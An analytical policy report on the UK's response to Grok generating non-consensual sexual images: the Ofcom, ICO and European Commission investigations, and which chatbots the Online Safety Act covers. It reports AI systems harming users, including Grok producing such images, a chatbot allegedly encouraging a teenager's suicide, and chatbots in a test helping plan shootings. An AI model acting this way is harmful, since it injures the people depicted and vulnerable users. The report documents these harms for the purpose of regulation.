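Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), a running notice of its online research last updated in August 2026, briefly describes the method. In February and March, Ofcom's own researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled to access X and record how it worked, keeping contact with other users to a minimum. The notice links this work directly to the investigation of X. It mentions Grok on X but not standalone Grok, which had raised the most concern in reporting by Reuters and the Guardian.

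The audit could have been the best available check on Starmer's claim. Ofcom's researchers were working in the weeks after he made it, and their findings could be used as evidence in a legal case. But by early December Ofcom had not published any results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they support him. The secrecy does not suggest a result either way, because the law generally prevents Ofcom from disclosing information about a particular business that it obtains through its regulatory work, as it explained in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply of 4 February to a member of the public. It may reveal the results only if it issues a decision that relies on them.

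Ofcom also planned research for the summer and autumn on what children's accounts can see on X. The notice says this research is not part of the Grok investigation.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

When Starmer spoke on 16 February, Ofcom's case against X was five weeks old. Ofcom had confirmed in its reply of 4 February that it had issued no notice of contravention to X or xAI and had not penalised X for failing to complete a risk assessment. It would not say whether X had sent it one. Companies have to submit their risk assessments only if Ofcom asks for them.

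Ofcom's next public step involving X was unrelated to Grok. In May, it accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom had published no finding from its Grok investigation by 14 October, when it narrowed the investigation.

The reason was a fault in X's age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X is supposed to show pornography only to users who have shown they are adults. Ofcom found that in certain circumstances, accounts that had not passed the check could still see it. X fixed the fault immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, to concentrate on illegal content and finish sooner.

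The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led Ofcom to open the case. The investigation had therefore produced at least one definite improvement for British users, but not on the problem Starmer was talking about. Ofcom made no finding on the children's duties, so X was not cleared on those either, and Ofcom said it might return to them if it received new information.

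The narrowed case still covers the most important questions about Grok. Intimate image abuse and CSAM are both illegal content, so Ofcom can still decide whether X took proportionate steps to prevent them and removed them quickly. It can also decide whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, the question officials described in January as the centre of the case. The main question dropped is whether X did enough to keep children from seeing pornography, including any that Grok made.

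X's record in the European Union suggests that it may have trouble with the risk assessment question. EU law requires very large platforms to publish yearly reports on the risks their services pose. Vergnolle examined X's three reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, even though X had built it into the site. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". British law requires different documents, and X may have written a better assessment for Ofcom. If it did, it would need to explain why it had treated Grok differently in Britain.

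Before it can fine X, Ofcom must still issue a provisional notice of contravention, consider X's reply and make a final decision. By early December it had not announced a provisional notice. In October it said it aimed to publish another update "later this year", but the case page had no new update on 2 December. The investigation had by then been running for almost eleven months, although Kendall had told MPs in January that it must not take "months and months".

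### The Information Commissioner and the European Commission

Two other regulators are investigating the same events under different laws. One of them, the ICO (2026), opened formal investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. It is asking whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built enough safeguards into Grok to stop people making harmful pictures from that data. It is also examining the companies' technical choices and how Grok turned people's photographs into sexual images.

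The ICO's case could matter more for standalone Grok than Ofcom's, because it covers xAI and the development of Grok itself. The ICO can issue enforcement notices and fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom's 10% limit applies only to revenue from regulated services, so the ICO's maximum is higher for a large company that earns less than 40% of its turnover from those services.

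When the ICO opened the investigations, it said it had not yet decided whether there was enough evidence that either company had broken the law. If it finds enough, it must consider the companies' response before making a final decision. It said it would not comment further while the investigations continued, and it had announced no decision by early December.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its site, including the spread of illegal content and harm to women. The other is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing Grok's features. The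 Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised".

The European Commission opened this case 12 days after X announced its restrictions. An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a "critical stress test" for the EU law. She argued that if regulators cannot secure consequences over CSAM, which is clearly illegal, they will struggle with more contested material. Such cases can take years. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), also from 3 December, gives preliminary findings on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in proceedings the Commission opened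 in April 2024. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it makes a final decision and sets any fine.

| | Ofcom | ICO | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 2026 | 12 January | 3 February | 26 January |
| Companies | X | X and xAI | X |
| Includes standalone Grok | No | Yes | No |
| Subject | Illegal content | Use of personal data | Risks of adding Grok to X |
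| Position in early December | Open, no finding | No decision announced | Undecided |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Which kind of victory the evidence supports

The evidence about Grok's public account supports Starmer's claim if "won" means that X gave way and the flood of public images subsided. That mattered a good deal to the women affected, because a public picture does harm that a picture on one person's phone may not. X made its changes within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, whereas the legal case has gone on for most of a year, so a government that mainly wanted to stop the public abuse quickly had some reason to be pleased.

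The tests of Grok in private contradict the stronger version of the claim. Reuters obtained non-consensual images in two-thirds of its attempts less than three weeks before Starmer wrote that Grok could no longer make them. Starmer did not limit his statement to Grok on X. The government could perhaps argue that he meant only that, but CBS News had found problems there too. The new creation offence also applied whether or not anyone shared the image, so on the government's own view of the law a private image was still abuse.

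The three regulators' cases do not yet support any claim of victory. No regulator in Britain or the EU has found that X or xAI broke the law over Grok, and none has cleared them. Kendall's statement that Musk and Grok "flouted British laws" therefore remains an accusation, though a plausible one. Without a ruling, there is also no official account of what went wrong inside the companies for other chatbot developers to learn from. Ofcom may still provide one for X, but not for standalone Grok.

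## Which chatbots the Online Safety Act already covered

On 3 February 2026, thirteen days before Starmer's visit to Putney, Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X but could not investigate how people made illegal images with standalone Grok. Its statement describes the "legal loophole" the government later promised to close. The Act already covered many chatbots, though often only part of what they produced, so the loophole was narrower than the phrase "all AI bots" suggests.

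The gap also predated the Grok dispute. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, published on 18 December 2025, describes the same limits. Earlier that month, Kendall had told a Commons committee that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots.

### Covered services and covered outputs

The Act applies to services based on what people can do on them, and has no separate category for chatbots. It covers a chatbot that fits the definition of a user-to-user service or a search service, or that can produce pornography, for which the Act has separate rules. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library overview, gives social media, forums, message boards and dating apps as examples of user-to-user services, and Google and Bing as examples of search services.

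By Ofcom's account, a chatbot is entirely outside the Act only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot, and not with other users.
- The chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
- The chatbot cannot generate pornographic content.

The pornography rules exclude content that consists only of text, so a chatbot that writes explicit stories but makes no pictures, video or sound can still be outside the Act.

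Ofcom pointed out in the same statement that even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. The illegal content duties apply only to user-generated content and search content, and the Act defines both terms in ways that leave out much of what chatbots do.

Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets two conditions for user-generated content. A user must have generated it directly on the service, or uploaded or shared it there, and another user must be able to encounter it through the service. Content that a user makes with an automated tool counts as the user's own, so an AI-generated picture can qualify. But a picture that a chatbot makes for someone in a private chat does not meet the second condition, because no other user can encounter it.

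Under Section 55, a bot also counts as a user if it interacts with user-generated content and the company providing the service does not control it. An outsider's bot that posts on a social network is therefore treated like a person with an account, while the network's own bot is not.

Section 57 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines search content as what people may encounter "in or via search results". Search results are whatever the search engine presents in response to a user's request, which can be typed, spoken or made with an image. "Via" covers a page that the user reaches by clicking on a result, but not what the user then does on that site. Paid advertisements and news publishers' content do not count. Under section 25 of the Act, a search service's duties cover only its search content and how its search engine is designed and run. When an assistant draws a picture without looking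 anything up, the picture is not search content, even if the assistant can search the web.

Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* has separate rules for pornographic content that a company itself publishes or displays, and these rules cover private conversations. Section 79 expressly includes content that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user sees it, and however briefly. Section 81 requires the company to use highly effective age checks so that children cannot normally encounter the content, to keep a written record of those checks, and to publish a summary. But Part 5 does not require the company to prevent or remove illegal images.

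Starmer's explanation that legislation struggles to keep up with technology is therefore only partly right. The clause about prompts was in the Act when Parliament passed it in 2023. Parliament had foreseen that people would use AI to generate pornography in private. It acted to keep children away from that pornography but did not extend the illegal content duties to the same situation.

### Five chatbots compared

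The table applies both tests, of the service and of its outputs, to five kinds of chatbot.

| Chatbot | Does the Act cover the service? | Which outputs does it cover? | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service | Text and images that other X users can encounter | Illegal content duties; protection of children |
| Standalone Grok | Yes, because it can generate pornography | Pornographic images, video and audio | Age checks |
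| General assistant that searches the web | Yes, as a search service | Answers that present search results | Illegal content duties for search services; protection of children |
| Companion service where users publish their own characters | Yes, as a user-to-user service | The published characters; lawyers dispute whether private chats count | Illegal content duties; protection of children |
| Private chatbot with neither search nor sharing | Only if it can generate pornography | None, or pornographic images, video and audio | None, or age checks |

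The categories can overlap. A search assistant that generates pornographic images must also check users' ages, and one that adds a group chat also becomes a user-to-user service.

Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that Grok on X is "clearly in scope" because X users can post or see its images. X's illegal content duties therefore covered those images. Those duties had applied since March 2025, nine months before the surge.

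X could still dispute who made the pictures. Grok and X both belong to Musk, so Grok's account is probably controlled by X or someone acting for it. In that case, Grok is not a user under section 55. *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Winston Taylor, argues that the output of a provider's own bot is not user-generated content and so does not oblige the provider to act. On that argument, Grok's public replies would be X's content and fall outside the illegal content duties.

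The argument is weaker for Grok than for a bot that posts unprompted. Someone who replied to a woman's photograph with "put her in a bikini" was using an automated tool on it, and section 55 counts the result as that person's content. Anyone who then reposted the picture was sharing it like any other image. Ofcom's decision to investigate suggests that it reads the Act this way, but it has not yet had to defend that reading in a final decision.

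Private chats with Grok inside X are harder to classify. Ofcom said in its February statement that images made without a search are covered if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", but a note to the statement refers to content "shared by users with each other". X users can easily post a picture from a private chat publicly. The first wording could cover the picture before anyone posts it, while the note seems to cover it only afterwards.

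Simmons & Simmons noted on 15 January that Ofcom's investigation of X would not address the use of Grok to create the images, because the new offence of creating such images was not yet in force or a priority offence under the Act.

### Why the same picture fell outside the Act on standalone Grok

Suppose someone uploads the same photograph to standalone Grok and types the same request. The picture appears in a private window where no other user can encounter it, so it is not user-generated content. It is not a search result either, because Grok made it by altering a photograph the user supplied. The illegal content duties therefore do not apply, even if the picture is CSAM. The person who asked for it may have committed a crime, but the Act does not require xAI to try to prevent it.

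If that person then posts the picture on X, X's duties apply. Ofcom says it makes no difference whether a user created an image on the platform or brought it from elsewhere. Musk's social network therefore had to deal with such images, although the Act did not require his chatbot company to stop people making them.

Lawyers have sometimes overstated this gap. Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by standalone Grok "in this case", and that it was still considering whether xAI had broken the pornography rules. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026) went further, reporting that Ofcom had confirmed that xAI's Grok has no user-to-user or search element and so falls outside the Act.

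A chatbot's features could also change whether the Act covers it. Standalone Grok's answers may be search content if it looks up web pages to produce them, and its users' pictures may be user-generated content if other users can see them there. Winston Taylor gives the example of Meta, which made conversations with its Meta AI chatbot public. Wired found in June that Grok was hosting sexualised fakes of famous women, which raises the same question, but it is unclear from the reports whether other users could come across them within Grok itself.

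### What Ofcom could ask xAI about age checks

Ofcom had been questioning xAI since the start of the dispute. xAI replied on 9 January, the same day as X, and Ofcom then urgently asked xAI to clarify how it was protecting UK users. In February Ofcom said it was still demanding answers and was considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance with the age-check duty.

The duty almost certainly applies. Rei-Anderson (2026), a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, regards this as certain in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, because Grok's terms of service explicitly allow users to generate pornographic content. xAI also could not easily argue that its users publish the pictures. Under section 226, which helps to identify who is responsible for a service that displays pornography, a company that makes a generating tool available counts as controlling what the tool generates.

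Ofcom could therefore ask xAI what it does to check a user's age before Grok makes a pornographic image, how well the method works, and whether xAI has kept the required record and published the summary. xAI's decision in March to limit image generation to paying subscribers would not settle the matter, because payment alone does not show that the subscriber is an adult.

Ofcom does not appear to have announced whether it will open such a case. Even a successful one would do little for the women in the pictures, because an adult who passed the age check could still use Grok to undress a colleague in a photo without xAI breaching its duty under Part 5. Some of the pictures might not require an age check. The Act defines pornographic content as content that can reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or principally for sexual arousal, and a picture of a woman in a bikini may not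 qualify.

Ofcom had already used the age-check duty against nudification tools. *Ofcom investigates porn websites over child safety violations* (2025), from the Christian charity CARE, describes an investigation into whether Itai Tech, which provides a nudification tool, checked its users' ages. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) notes that by January Ofcom had fined an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks. Under the Act, Ofcom could penalise such a site for letting children in, but not for making fake nudes of people in private for its adult users.

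### Assistants that search, and chatbots that do not

Whether the Act covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT can change from one answer to the next. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) treats a tool that provides live internet results as a search service. Its example is a chatbot that answers a health question with material from advice websites and patient forums.

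Suppose a user asks an assistant where to buy an illegal weapon. If the assistant searches the web and presents what it finds, the answer is probably search content, and the company has duties about it. If the assistant gives the same answer from what its model learned in training, the answer is not search content, though the user may not know where it came from.

Lawyers question whether the Act's search duties cover even chatbots that search the web. Rei-Anderson points out that search results must respond to "a search request made by the user", whereas a chatbot often runs searches the user didn't ask for, using queries it wrote itself. He also thinks the duties would cover at most what the chatbot finds, not what its model adds. Winston Taylor reads the definition of search results more broadly. Nothing in it limits them to copies of other people's material, so a summary written by the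 chatbot could count.

Ofcom has the stronger argument about requests. The Act allows people to search "by any means", and most people would say that someone who types a question and receives an answer taken from several websites has searched. Winston Taylor raises the more difficult problem that some AI companies may not control the search engine they rely on. If an assistant sends its queries to another company's engine, it is unclear whether the assistant is itself a search service or only uses one.

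Ofcom has admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT fall into a grey area under the Act, according to MLex, and Ofcom's Mark Bunting described its approach as "case by case". The government's promise to bring chatbots "clearly" into scope therefore has some justification, even for services that Ofcom thinks the Act already covers.

How the Act applies to a private chatbot without search or sharing is much less open to dispute. Winston Taylor gives the example of Replika, an AI companion. Other users cannot encounter what someone says to it or what it replies, so it is not a user-to-user service. The firm compares it to a game in which players never meet. The provider of such a chatbot has no illegal content duties under the Act, even if the chatbot encourages a user to commit a crime, but the provider must check users' ages if the chatbot can produce pornographic pictures.

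### Ofcom's broader reading of November 2024

Ofcom wrote its open letter on 8 November 2024, after an American teenager died who had become close to a chatbot that imitated someone from *Game of Thrones*. Users of another service had also made chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died.

The letter said that a site is a user-to-user service if its users can create chatbots and make them available to others. It also said that "any text, images or videos" these chatbots create are user-generated content. On that reading, the illegal content duties cover private conversations with a published chatbot as well as the chatbot itself.

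Rei-Anderson considers this reading questionable. Content has to be something another user may encounter, and he thinks a conversation that stays between one user and a bot would probably not qualify. Ofcom's statement of February 2026 gives his view some support. In it, Ofcom said that the illegal content duties do not apply to one-to-one interactions with a chatbot that involve no searching or sharing, and it made no exception for characters created by other users.

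The wording of section 55 leaves room for both views. Suppose Anna publishes a character and Ben talks to it. Ofcom's reading works if the character's replies are Anna's content, made with a tool she applies, because Ben is then another user who encounters them. It also works if the character itself counts as a user, which is possible if the company does not control it. But Anna may have written only a short description, while the company's model writes every reply. It is at least as natural to say that the company controls the character, or that Ben is using the tool. In either case, no user other than Ben sees the replies. And when Anna talks to her own character, there is no second user on any reading.

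If Rei-Anderson is right, a company would have to deal with an illegal character in its public library, but would have no such duty about what an apparently harmless character says to users in private, even though the worst harm may come from those conversations.

Even when the Act covers a chatbot's reply, the reply may not count as illegal content, because many crimes require a particular state of mind, such as intent. Winston Taylor points out that companies must consider state of mind when they judge whether content is illegal, but that the Act does not specify whose counts when a chatbot produced the content. Under section 59, a bot's output can amount to an offence, but the firm reads this as covering only the conduct, not the intent. The problem is smaller for CSAM, which is illegal to possess however it was made, than for text, where a threat or encouragement may be criminal only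 if someone meant it.

Some campaigners thought Ofcom had been too vague. In April 2025 Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation called its response to chatbots "muddled and confused", according to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025). He said Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties. Ofcom's letter had said five months earlier that some could, but it concentrated on what the Act covered, and Ofcom did not set out the limits as plainly until December 2025.

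### The case against Novi

On 15 January 2026, three days after it opened its case against X, Ofcom began investigating Novi, the company behind the companion chatbot site Joi.com. Ofcom (2026) put the service's monthly audience at nearly 6.5 million people worldwide, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK.

Ofcom suspects that Novi, a small companion service, failed to keep children from pornography. It could open a case on that suspicion without showing that anyone had made an illegal image, whereas it was unable to investigate the making of illegal images with standalone Grok. The Novi case is more like the age-check case that Ofcom was considering against xAI.

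Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) cites sections 12 and 36, which apply to user-to-user services, rather than Part 5. Section 12 requires these services to protect children from harmful content, including by using highly effective age checks if they allow pornography. Section 36 requires them to assess in writing whether children are likely to use the service. Ofcom has also relied on section 12 against conventional pornography sites, as in its *Investigation into the provider of Xgroovy.com’s compliance* (2025), which it closed in September 2026 after issuing a decision.

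Ofcom must therefore think that users can encounter each other's content on Joi.com, though it has not said which feature allows this. The choice of section could matter if Novi contests the case. Pornographic content cannot fall under both section 12 and Part 5, because Part 5 excludes anything user-generated. If the pornography in this case is pictures that a character sends in private, section 12 covers them only on something like the broad reading in Ofcom's 2024 letter. On the narrower reading, they fall under Part 5. Novi would need effective age checks either way, but the case could produce the first formal decision on whether a private conversation with a chatbot can count as user-generated content.

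## Whether the Grok case supports a rule for every chatbot

When Starmer said in Putney that the government had to do "it" with all AI bots, he went from a dispute with one company to a policy for a whole industry. His reasoning has five steps:

1. People used Grok to make illegal images, and X let them.
2. The government threatened action, and X gave way because of the threat.
3. Other chatbots pose the same kind of danger.
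4. What worked on X would work on the companies that run them.
5. The government should therefore do the same with every chatbot.

The first step is well supported, although no regulator has yet ruled that X broke the law. The second is partly true, because British pressure very probably contributed to X's retreat, but X faced other pressure too. Starmer offered no evidence for the third or fourth. His conclusion also calls for a different remedy, since the government had threatened X under an existing law and now promised a new one.

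This is an argument from victory. Starmer mixed it with an argument from the gap in the law, which starts from what Ofcom could not do:

1. Ofcom could investigate X over the images because the Online Safety Act covered X.
2. It could not do the same with standalone Grok, which could make the same images.
3. Other chatbots can also produce illegal content that the Act does not reach.
4. Some of their providers will not prevent this unless the law makes them.
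5. The Act should therefore cover these chatbots too.

The two arguments are in tension. In the UK government's February press release, Starmer said the action on Grok had "sent a clear message that no platform gets a free pass", and in the next sentence he said the government was closing loopholes. Those loopholes would hardly matter if every company had heeded the message.

### What the success against X supports

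If X backed down because of threats under the existing Act, then the Act can work against a company it covers. That is a reason to enforce it faster and more often, but weak evidence that a new law is needed.

A supporter of the new rule could reply that X gave way only because it feared a fine or a block, and that ministers have no comparable threat against a company the Act does not cover. This is a good reply, but it makes the missing legal power, rather than the victory over X, the reason to legislate. The victory then only illustrates how useful such a power can be.

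Companies sometimes change without a British law requiring it. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, closed to under-18s after the death of Sewell Setzer, the American teenager whose case helped prompt Ofcom's open letter of 2024. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who founded the children's charity 5Rights, described this to the Lords on 18 March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). She added that many other chatbots without this restriction could take its place.

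Pressing companies one at a time is difficult when they are little known. Before threatening Novi's small companion site on the radio, a prime minister would have had to explain what it was.

### What the gap around standalone Grok supports

The argument from the gap is stronger because its second step is a fact about the law, which Ofcom confirmed, and accepting it doesn't require guessing at Musk's motives. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which was responsible for the policy by December, relied on this fact when it opened a consultation on the new rule. Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok "in the same way" as X, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

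The same company developed both versions of Grok. X quickly restricted Grok's public account, but Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok in private. The contrast might seem to show the effect of a law, as if the two versions were an experiment.

But the two versions differed in other ways. The public pictures embarrassed X for as long as they stayed up, while private ones caused no embarrassment until a journalist wrote about them. Some of the Reuters images may also have come from private chats inside X, which the Act may partly cover. Apple also put pressure on standalone Grok. The comparison is therefore consistent with the argument based on the gap in the law, but doesn't prove it.

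The fourth step, that some providers will not act unless the law makes them, is harder to judge. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama produced no such images in the Reuters test, even though the illegal content duties did not require their providers to prevent them in private chats. A sceptic can therefore fairly say that the Grok case is evidence about one careless company.

Supporters of the rule can answer that legal duties exist mainly for companies that would otherwise do nothing, and that a company can drop a voluntary safeguard whenever a rival gains users without one. This answer is convincing for image abuse. The refusals by xAI's rivals show that the duty is feasible, and companies that already meet it have less to fear. The same test weakens Musk's complaint in January that Britain was singling him out, at least for those three systems. But a rule covering every chatbot and every kind of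 illegal content needs evidence from beyond the Grok case.

### How typical Grok was

The abuse on X was unusual among chatbot harms because anyone could watch it happen. Most chatbot conversations are private and consist largely of text.

| | Grok's public images on X | Private text conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | The person pictured, who may never have used Grok | Usually the user, or someone the user goes on to harm |
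| Who can see it | Any user of X | The user, and the company if it looks |
| How outsiders find out | By reading X | From tests, published chats or bereaved families |
| Whether it is illegal | Often clear from the picture | Often depends on wording and intent |
| How the harm arises | From a single picture | Sometimes over weeks of conversation |

Ministers used this contrast to argue for the rule. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, said parents should not have to wonder what a chatbot was telling their child "behind a closed door". DCMS added that such conversations often last for hours and that regulators find the harm harder to detect. This is a better reason for a general duty than anything Starmer said about Grok, because public outrage cannot replace regulation when the public does not see the conversations. But the same privacy makes it hard to know how common the harm is.

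The worst alleged harm from chatbots is suicide, which has nothing to do with pictures. The best-known cases are those of two American teenagers. Kidron told the Lords that a chatbot had coerced and bullied one of them, Sewell Setzer, and finally encouraged him to kill himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, had come to Parliament on 5 March to speak about him. The other, Adam Raine, killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. According to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies advanced AI, cited his death when it called for more research and safeguards. Neither death shows how often chatbots behave this way, and it is difficult to establish how much a conversation contributed to a suicide.

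Kidron also cited a test by the CCDH, the organisation that had estimated the number of Grok's sexualised images. In March it reported that eight of the ten chatbots it tested would help someone plan a shooting in the United States. They helped rehearse attacks, gave tactical advice and identified possible sites, in scenarios that included a school and a synagogue. One wished the user "happy (and safe) shooting!" The test measures what a chatbot will do for a researcher, and most people who ask such things in earnest will never attack anyone. Still, most of the chatbots failed it, whereas Grok was the exception among the four systems Reuters tested on undressing people in photographs.

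Kidron's most recent example was much weaker. Someone had sent her messages about Alexa+, Amazon's AI voice assistant, including a Reddit post in which a parent said the assistant had interrupted a young girl's story to ask what she was wearing. Nobody appears to have verified the post.

The two deaths also complicate the government's account of the gap, because neither involved a wholly unregulated "standalone" chatbot like those in its examples. Character.AI users publish characters for one another, so on the broad reading in Ofcom's 2024 letter, the Act already covers those characters' private replies. ChatGPT can search the web, so the Act covers some of its answers. A rule limited to services entirely outside the Act could miss the replies that worry people most, which are those the model writes itself within a partly covered service.

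### How many people use chatbots

Even a small failure rate can affect many people when chatbots are widely used. Ofcom found that eight in 10 UK children and 64% of adults had used one in the previous six months, according to a survey published on 24 November (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots vs. two thirds of adults*, 2026).

Sources differ on which children the 81% figure covers. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives it for ages 11 to 17. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives it for internet users aged 8 to 17, from a survey of 2,004 children and their parents in August and September. Ofcom (2026) put use of AI among 8- to 17-year-olds at 56% in an earlier publication, but that figure measured something different, so the two cannot show how fast use grew.

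More than a third of the children who used chatbots did so daily. Schoolwork was a common reason, given by 53%. Only 9% said they used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to. If 81% of online children aged 8 to 17 use chatbots, that comes to about 7% of all of them:

0.81 × 0.09 ≈ 0.07.

The share is lower if the 81% applies only to the older children. Either way, it is a small minority of a very large group, and using a chatbot for company is not in itself harmful.

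What people say they use a chatbot for may also understate how they relate to it, since a child can use one for homework and still feel as if they are talking to a friend. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go to for millions of children* surveyed 1,000 British children and found that 35% of those who used chatbots said it was like talking to a friend.

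Adults use chatbots for comfort too. In the AI Security Institute's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, and 4% did so every day. General assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for nearly six in ten of these uses, which is a point in favour of a broad rule. In February Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation welcomed action against "high-risk" chatbots. A government could take that to mean only companion apps, and a rule limited to those would miss the general assistants that people often use for companionship.

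### Similar chatbots under different rules

In its December announcement, the government based its case more on consistency than on Grok. DCMS said that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections because only one of them searches the web or lets users share content. The government wanted people to have the same protection from illegal content wherever they encounter it.

Politicians had made this argument before the Grok dispute. In late 2025 a peer complained in the Lords that some companies treated generative AI as a search service under the Act while others argued the opposite, according to Parallel Parliament. In November 2025 a minister told the Commons that the government was still reviewing the Act's scope, according to Westminster Brief. Ofcom's Mark Bunting had told MPs in April 2025 that the legal position was "not entirely clear", The Star reported. CMS's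 *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025) reports that Kendall told a committee in December 2025 that she was considering new rules and was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with AI tools. Ministers were therefore already planning to regulate chatbots, for different reasons, when the Grok dispute gave them a vivid example.

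The consistency argument is strongest when applied to a single service. The Act may cover an answer that an assistant found on the web but not the same answer from its model's training, though the danger is the same. The present rule also gives companies a small reason to switch off web search for risky questions, since they have fewer duties when the assistant answers without searching.

The argument is weaker as a case for regulating "all AI bots", because it depends on the risks being similar. Parliament had a reason to treat shared and private content differently, since a fake nude does more damage when thousands of people see it. A retailer's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries poses very little of the risk that a companion chatbot does. A law that consistently matched its rules to the risks would place much lighter requirements on the retailer.

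Graham Smith, a lawyer who has written about the Act since before it passed, observes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that its supporters tend to picture its targets as giant social networks. But the government had estimated that the Act would cover 25,000 British providers, 80% of which had fewer than ten employees. Smith does not discuss the extension to AI services in that article, but ministers could make the same mistake with chatbots if they wrote the rule with xAI in mind and most of the businesses it affected were small firms using someone else's model.

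### Whether the Act's duties suit chatbots

Parliament wrote the illegal content duties for services on which material spreads from one user to another. Rei-Anderson thinks this makes the duties a poor fit for chatbots, even if the law declares that they apply. The Act requires companies to consider their algorithms and how "easily, quickly and widely" content may spread when they assess risks. It uses the word "algorithm" 22 times without defining it, and he suspects it means the systems that choose what social media users see, not the language model that writes a chatbot's replies. Chatbots' answers are also unpredictable, so risk assessment methods developed for social media may not suit them.

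The duty to remove illegal content quickly shows the problem. By the time a private reply exists, its only reader has usually seen it.

Ofcom's record adds to the worry. Lorna Woods, a retired law professor whose work helped shape the Act, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November that Ofcom's codes had concentrated on two things specifically mentioned in the Act, takedown systems and age checks. (The witnesses had not yet been able to check the transcript.) Neither would do much to stop a chatbot from producing illegal material for an adult.

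Woods and Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary who helped produce the original plan for the Act, give the best reply. They defend the Act as a duty of care, which makes companies examine and address the risks of what they build. Wright told the committee that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. On this view, the spread of content is only one factor among several, and the main duty applies to chatbots without much difficulty. A provider can test whether its model produces illegal material, train it to refuse, and put a filter between the model and the user. DCMS similarly described the future duty as assessing the risk that a service "produces" illegal content and taking steps to reduce it.

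Rei-Anderson's objection is therefore strong against adding chatbots to the Act's list of services and changing nothing else, but much weaker against duties based on what a model generates.

### Private conversations

Rei-Anderson also warns that the duties could lead companies to monitor individual conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and crimes, and a company that had to show it was catching illegal content might scan every conversation and keep the evidence.

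AI companies already monitor users to some extent. Rei-Anderson gives the example of OpenAI, whose automated system flagged the account of a person in Canada for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI suspended the account but did not tell the police, and the person later carried out a school shooting. Canada's AI minister summoned the company to explain. So companies face demands to monitor users more closely even without a British rule, and a clear law could limit monitoring as well as require it.

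A company can also prevent much illegal output without anyone reading a conversation. For example, a model can refuse to undress a woman in a photograph without reporting the user or storing the request. The risk to privacy is greatest for harms that emerge slowly, because detecting them requires analysing a long stretch of conversation.

The seriousness of the risk depends partly on what the Act already requires, which is disputed. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft law, told the Lords committee that Parliament had expected companies to look for illegal content proactively, and that Ofcom denied they had to. Extending the duties to chatbots would mean more scanning if Collins is right than if Ofcom is. Canada settled the question for its own new law by stating in the bill that companies have no duty to scan proactively. British ministers could do something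 similar for private chats, but they would then rely on safeguards in the model to catch what a scan might have found.

### Hosts of open models

An open model is one whose files anyone can download and run. The website Hugging Face hosts many such models for download, and Rei-Anderson asks how Hugging Face could assess the risk of illegal output from each one. A social network deals with finished posts, whereas a model can produce an unlimited number of outputs, and anyone who downloads it can alter it.

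The simplest answer is to put the duty on whoever offers a working chatbot to the public. The government moved in this direction in December, when it proposed covering "user-facing" services and consulting on targeted exemptions, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). A company that built a companion app on an open model would have to assess the app, but the site that supplied the model would not.

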